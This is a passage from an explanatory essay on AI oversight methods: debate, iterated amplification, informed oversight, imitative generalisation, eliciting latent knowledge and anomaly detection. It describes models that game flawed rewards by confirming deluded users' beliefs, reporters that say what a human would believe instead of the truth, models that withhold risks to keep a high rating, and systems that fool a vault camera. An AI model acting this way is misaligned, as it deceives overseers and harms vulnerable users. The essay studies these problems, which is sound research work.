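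Figures borrowed loosely from the earlier studies give a rough idea of how often this might happen. If a rule based on visible features classified 78 of 100 patients' photographs correctly and the network classified 97 correctly, they would disagree about 19 to 25 of the photographs, and the network would be wrong in at most three of those disagreements. A judge who always preferred the argument that made sense would therefore choose the wrong answer for at least 19 of the 100 patients.

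Alice has one good reply. She could point out that in past disagreements of this kind, the pattern she recognises was right far more often than the rule. A judge can check that claim against patients' files. But a hospital could collect that evidence without a debate, and the evidence has the usual weakness of a track record. For a question such as whether an untried policy will work, there may be no record to cite.

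Debate would do less damage here if the judge didn't have to pick a winner. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. In prover-estimator debate, a claim that Alice can't break into answerable parts should fail. Neither rule fully solves the problem, because Bob's argument about the disc is simple, rests on true statements and would be right most of the time.

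The effect could be worse in training than in a single debate. If the judge kept siding with the visible rule, training would reward the network for giving the rule's answer, and its accuracy could fall from 97 per cent towards 78. Irving and colleagues accept that debate may produce weaker systems, but reply that people may not want answers nobody can explain, because such answers could be less trustworthy and so dangerous to use. That is a good reason for caution about an untested plan from a very powerful system, but it is much less convincing for a medical test with years of accurate results, where the lost accuracy would harm patients.

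## Amplification: building an overseer that can use what the model learned

A debate judge can reward only what the debaters can put into an argument, so the network that reads retinas could lose to a rule about the shape of the optic disc. Other proposals try to strengthen the overseer by giving a person enough machine help to use what the network has learned.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. The method is meant for tasks such as designing a city's transit system, where no one person can judge the result and the real outcome takes about ten years to become clear.

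A person splits a question into smaller ones, gives each to a separate copy of a model, and combines the copies' answers. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly, then repeat the process with the improved model. At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only what they could have answered alone. Once the model has learned to answer those questions, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer too. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

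### One question as a tree

Suppose a city has to choose between a tram line and a network of bus lanes. Part of the tree, adapted from an example by Christiano and colleagues, might look like this:

- Which design is better?
  - Which would be more useful?
    - How many passengers will there be in ten years?
      - How many are there now?
      - How many do the counters miss?
      - How fast is the number growing?
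    - How many passengers can each design carry?
  - Which would cost less?
    - What did similar projects cost?
    - How does this project differ from them?
  - What could go wrong with each design?

Suppose the counters record 20,000 passengers a day and miss another 10 per cent, and the number grows by 2 per cent a year. Combining these answers gives 20,000 × 1.1 × 1.02¹⁰, or about 26,800 passengers a day in ten years. If trams can carry 30,000 and buses 24,000, only the trams have enough capacity. The person at the top of the tree sees only this conclusion and the extra cost of the trams, say €300 million. Whether the extra capacity is worth the money is a value judgement, and Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn such judgements along with the facts.

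If every question splits into three, ten levels of splitting produce 59,049 questions at the lowest level. Nobody has to work through them all, because in each round the model answers the sub-questions directly, using what it learned in earlier rounds.

The tree doesn't show how the finished model reaches its answers. Christiano and colleagues expect the model to find its own ways of solving problems, and they welcome this because solving a problem in separate pieces is often inefficient. The city's officials could therefore read a sensible tree about passengers and costs while the model's answer depended on something else.

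### What the 2018 experiments tested

The experiments used five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. In another, the model received a list that maps each of 64 numbers to another number, and had to find where a given number leads after many steps through the list. To find where 5 leads after 40 steps, one can ask where it leads after 20 steps, and then where that number leads after 20 more.

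A hand-written program split the questions, with no people involved. It could look up only one step of the list at a time, and without help it could follow two or three steps. Once the model had learned to follow that many, the program and the model together could follow up to seven, then up to 15, and so on.

The model learned all five tasks, at worst a little more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. The program had to demonstrate its method only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. So a model can learn to solve a problem from someone who knows only how to split it up. But Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

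### Knowledge that no sub-question reaches

Suppose a person with many copies of a model must judge whether a retina belongs to a man or a woman. The person could ask the copies about each feature that eye doctors can measure, but the combined answer would probably be close to the visible rule from the debate. The network did better because it had learned from other patients' photographs. To match it, the team might have to study those photographs again, so the tree of questions for one retina would include questions about hundreds of thousands of others. Somebody would also have to think of the right comparisons.

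Christiano calls knowledge like this inaccessible. Information is accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check also reports it correctly. Alice's next words are accessible, since anyone can wait and listen, but her thoughts may be inaccessible, even to people whose model predicts her words by representing her thoughts. In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Flint imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People there could train a model on a few hundred days of observations to predict where the planets will appear. They could check each prediction against the sky, but that wouldn't give them the law of gravity.

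An overseer may need some of a model's knowledge to judge what the model does. Someone watching a program that defends a computer network could see every message it sends and still not realise that a harmless-looking one lets an attacker in. Christiano calls the problem of giving the overseer enough of that knowledge "informed oversight".

One idea is to reward the model for explaining its actions. Its reward would be the overseer's rating of the action plus a bonus for how informative the explanation is. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that these two goals conflict when a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose an overseer would give a plan 8 points without an explanation but only 3 after learning about a hidden risk. If a full explanation earns a bonus of 4, the model gets 7 points for explaining the risk and 8 for staying silent. A bigger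 bonus would fix this case, but it could also lead the model to prefer bad plans that are easy to explain.

Christiano worries that people who refuse to act on knowledge they can't access would lose out to those who do act on it. He compares those who refuse to a company that judges every decision by numbers it can easily measure, and so uses up its customers' goodwill and lets its software become impossible to maintain.

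AI systems could also help people do science faster, until people understood what the model had learned. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, doubt that human understanding would always keep up with what models learn. Training a network to predict how proteins fold might take far less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If so, anyone who insisted on an explanation would always have less accurate predictions than the best available.

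### Searching for guidance that people can use

Imitative generalisation, also called learning the prior, tries to close this gap by having a computer search for knowledge in a form that people can use. Christiano proposed it in 2020, and Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a simplified version. The computer looks for written guidance, z, with the highest value of

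log prior(z) + the sum of log P(y given x and z) over all the labelled examples.

Here x is an example, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. The prior is how likely people think the guidance z is to be true before they see the data. P(y given x and z) is the probability people would give to the correct label if they looked at the photograph and assumed the guidance was true. So good guidance has to be believable and lead people to the right labels.

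Barnes's example is about dog breeds. In the labelled photographs, every husky is on snow, but in the new ones some are on grass. Suppose there are ten labelled photographs, half of them of huskies, and the people labelling them have never heard of the breed. The probabilities here are invented:

| Guidance | Prior | Probability of each correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a big, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf | 0.01 | 0.95 | −5.1 |
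| It is a husky if the bottom of the picture is white | 0.00001 | 0.95 | −12.0 |
| Go by your first impression | 0.1 | 0.5 | −9.2 |

The score in the first row is log 0.01 + 10 × log 0.95, using natural logarithms. The description of the dog scores highest. The rule about white pixels fits the photographs equally well, but people find it hard to believe that this is what "husky" means. The advice to go by first impressions is easy to believe but doesn't help anyone label the pictures.

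People then use the winning guidance to label some of the new photographs, and a network learns from their labels to label the rest. An ordinary network would have to extrapolate from what it learned on snow to dogs on grass. Here people make that step, and the network only has to copy their judgements on photographs of the same kind.

In practice, nobody could read every candidate or reliably score how plausible each one is. Barnes suggests asking people which of two candidates is more plausible and training models to predict their answers.

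The prior offers less protection when there is a lot of data. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled photographs, and snow is a slightly better clue than the look of the dog, so the rule about white pixels gives each correct label a probability of 0.99. That rule now scores −21.6, and the description of the dog scores −55.9. Guidance that describes the dog but adds that huskies in this collection are always on snow would also reach 0.99, and with a prior of 0.0001 it would score higher than both, at −19.3. People who followed it would know to ignore the snow in new photographs, but the search has to find that guidance first.

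The same reasoning could help with the minus nine for depression in the hospital index. "Depression protects patients" and "staff record depression mainly when little else is wrong" might fit the records equally well. People find the second explanation more plausible, so it would score higher, and a hospital with different recording habits could learn from it not to rely on the factor. For the imaginary link between skin cancer and pneumonia, nobody has a plausible explanation. The best guidance might just state that the link exists, which would help people predict deaths but not recognize when the link will fail.

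People's sense of what is plausible can also be wrong, as it was about larger operations for breast cancer. Enough data can overcome a low prior if the true guidance predicts better, but if false guidance seems more plausible and predicts equally well, the search will choose it.

### Guidance too long to read

A sentence is enough to describe a husky, but describing everything a vision network has learned might take an extremely long text. Barnes doubts that words can convey some kinds of knowledge efficiently, and notes that even dog breeds are easier to teach with pictures. She is less sure what would help people with a subject such as protein folding, since people are good at seeing but have no natural intuition for proteins.

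One answer is to let people consult the guidance without reading all of it. The guidance could be a library that only a model can search, with amplification or debate used to bring the relevant passages to the person. Imitative generalisation would then depend on those methods working, and would share their difficulties with long arguments that nobody can check.

Another answer is to use a neural network with notes on its parts as the guidance, so that people could leave some of the work to the network. A note might say that one unit responds to dogs' ears and another to huskies. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label the photographs. Written instructions would have to explain how to find an ear from a list of pixel values, but with an annotated network, the person only needs to know that the ear unit is active.

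The notes may be false, though. If someone labelled the snow detector "husky", the network would do just as well on the old photographs. Barnes hopes people would notice that ears, tail and fur make no difference to the supposed husky detector and would give the notes a low prior. That might work for dogs, but it is harder to see how it would work for a unit in the retinal network, because nobody knows which parts ought to contribute to a judgement of sex.

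Barnes calls the idea a research proposal with serious open questions and reports no experiment. *Notes on Learning the Prior* likewise says the idea is more useful as an instructive exercise than as a complete plan.

### A search for readable instructions

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, a study from the summer of 2025, Caleb Biddulph and colleagues compared two ways of improving a language model. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to earn more reward. The other method, GEPA, leaves the weights alone. A second language model repeatedly rewrites the first one's instructions and keeps the versions that earn more reward, so the system has to store what it learns as text.

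The researchers deliberately used flawed rewards. In one setting, the model earned more by agreeing with users' delusions, but only if the users tended to trust AI without checking. GEPA's instructions explicitly told the model to look through its notes on the user for signs of blind trust and to confirm the delusion if it found any. Models trained by reinforcement learning behaved similarly, but their written reasoning very rarely mentioned the user's level of trust.

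Across three settings, GEPA instructions that often led a model to exploit the reward described the exploit in a large majority of cases. Models trained by reinforcement learning described it less consistently. Deleting the bad instructions generally reduced the exploitation and improved performance on what the researchers wanted.

The text sometimes had effects that its plain meaning didn't reveal. After one such deletion, the remaining instructions told the model to use jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance". They didn't tell it to agree with deluded users, but the jargon alone tended to make it do so. Guidance for people could have a similar fault. The search in Barnes's proposal rewards whatever wording leads people to the right labels and sounds believable, so it could favour a persuasive phrase that pushes people towards an answer without giving them a good reason for it.

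In two of the three settings, no instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Biddulph and colleagues suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words, but they expect better search methods to narrow the gap. The experiment tested only part of what imitative generalisation needs, because models rather than people followed the instructions and the search did not reward instructions for being plausible to people.

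### A model that answers as a person would

Asking the model what it knows would be much easier, but Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explain why this may fail. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and the system picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show an old picture. If the system correctly predicts what the camera will show after such tampering, it presumably has some internal record that the tampering happened.

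The researchers want to add a "reporter", which reads the system's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on scenes where people are sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do well in that training. The direct translator finds the system's record of where the diamond is and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. In these scenes, people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

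Human mistakes make this worse. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and get ten wrong. A perfectly honest reporter disagrees with ten of the labels, while a perfect human simulator agrees with all of them, so training favours the simulator.

More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on installing sensors faster than a system can find ways to fool them. To get better labels, they also consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to trick other people and then label what really happened. This would rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates the best-informed viewer possible, who would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

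Imitative generalisation could in principle teach people that physics. However, the guidance that best predicts the video might describe the world without any concept like "diamond". People who adopted it could predict every pixel but might not know how to answer their original question. Christiano and colleagues call this difference between a model's concepts and people's an ontology mismatch.

Another approach is to penalise reporters for long computations. This might favour honesty, because a human simulator must work through a person's whole chain of inference, whereas a translator might only need to look up a fact that the system has already computed. But if the system's internal picture of the world is vast and unfamiliar, finding the diamond in it could take more work than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues think that a clever choice of training questions might still give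 the translator the advantage, but they leave this open.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest entry that proposed rewarding reporters for being sensitive to what is really happening. Two situations can produce identical video even though the diamond is safe in one and, in the other, a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so a reporter whose answers differ can't be a pure simulator. But it might not be honest either, since it could earn the same reward by letting its answers depend on some other hidden fact, such as the temperature in the vault.

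These objections come from thought experiments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can imagine a case that defeats it, because they want one that will still work on systems far stronger than today's. That is a sensible way to look for a guarantee, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is a more recent attempt to avoid the problem through training. It trains a model with evaluators that range from poor to good, and tells the model how good each one is. After training, the model is asked for the answer an ideal evaluator would want. The paper cites earlier evidence that models often have knowledge they don't express. Models can partly predict whether their own answers are right, and Collin Burns and colleagues found, without using labels, directions in networks' activity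 that track whether statements are true. But every evaluator in training has limits, so the model has to generalise from good evaluators to an ideal one. It might instead learn to say what a slightly better-informed person would believe.

### Reasons with no human translation

In the vault example, there is an honest answer that people would understand, and Christiano and colleagues deliberately restrict themselves to such questions. Asking the retinal network why it classified a photograph as a man's is harder, because the true reason may be a pattern that no one has a word for. A direct translator would have no words to translate it into. A human simulator could still produce an answer people would believe, such as that the disc was not very oval. The vault's operator could supply the correct answer for training, but no trusted person could do so here. A new word for the pattern would help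 only if people could learn its meaning from something other than the reporter's own account.

An overseer may do better to ask about a reason's consequences than to ask for the reason itself. People can understand a yes-or-no answer to "Would this prediction change if the hospital replaced its camera?" even if they have no name for the pattern behind the prediction. They can also replace the camera in some cases and check the answer, which gives them reliable answers for training a reporter. An honest reporter could then warn them about changes they hadn't tested. But as in the vault example, it is unclear whether a reporter trained this way would be honest about what people hadn't checked.

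The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also worked on a method that needs no translation. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the same vault example and describes a way to distinguish predictions that the diamond will really stay from predictions that it will only appear to. The idea is to learn what normally happens inside the model when it predicts a safe diamond, and to raise an alarm when it reaches the same prediction in an unusual way. The overseer has to detect that the two processes differ but doesn't have to understand either one.

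For a medical network, such an alarm might go off when a prediction that usually depends on the lungs depends instead on a mark left by the scanner. It would not have caught the asthma mistake, because asthma lowered the predicted risk in the same way for every asthmatic in the records.
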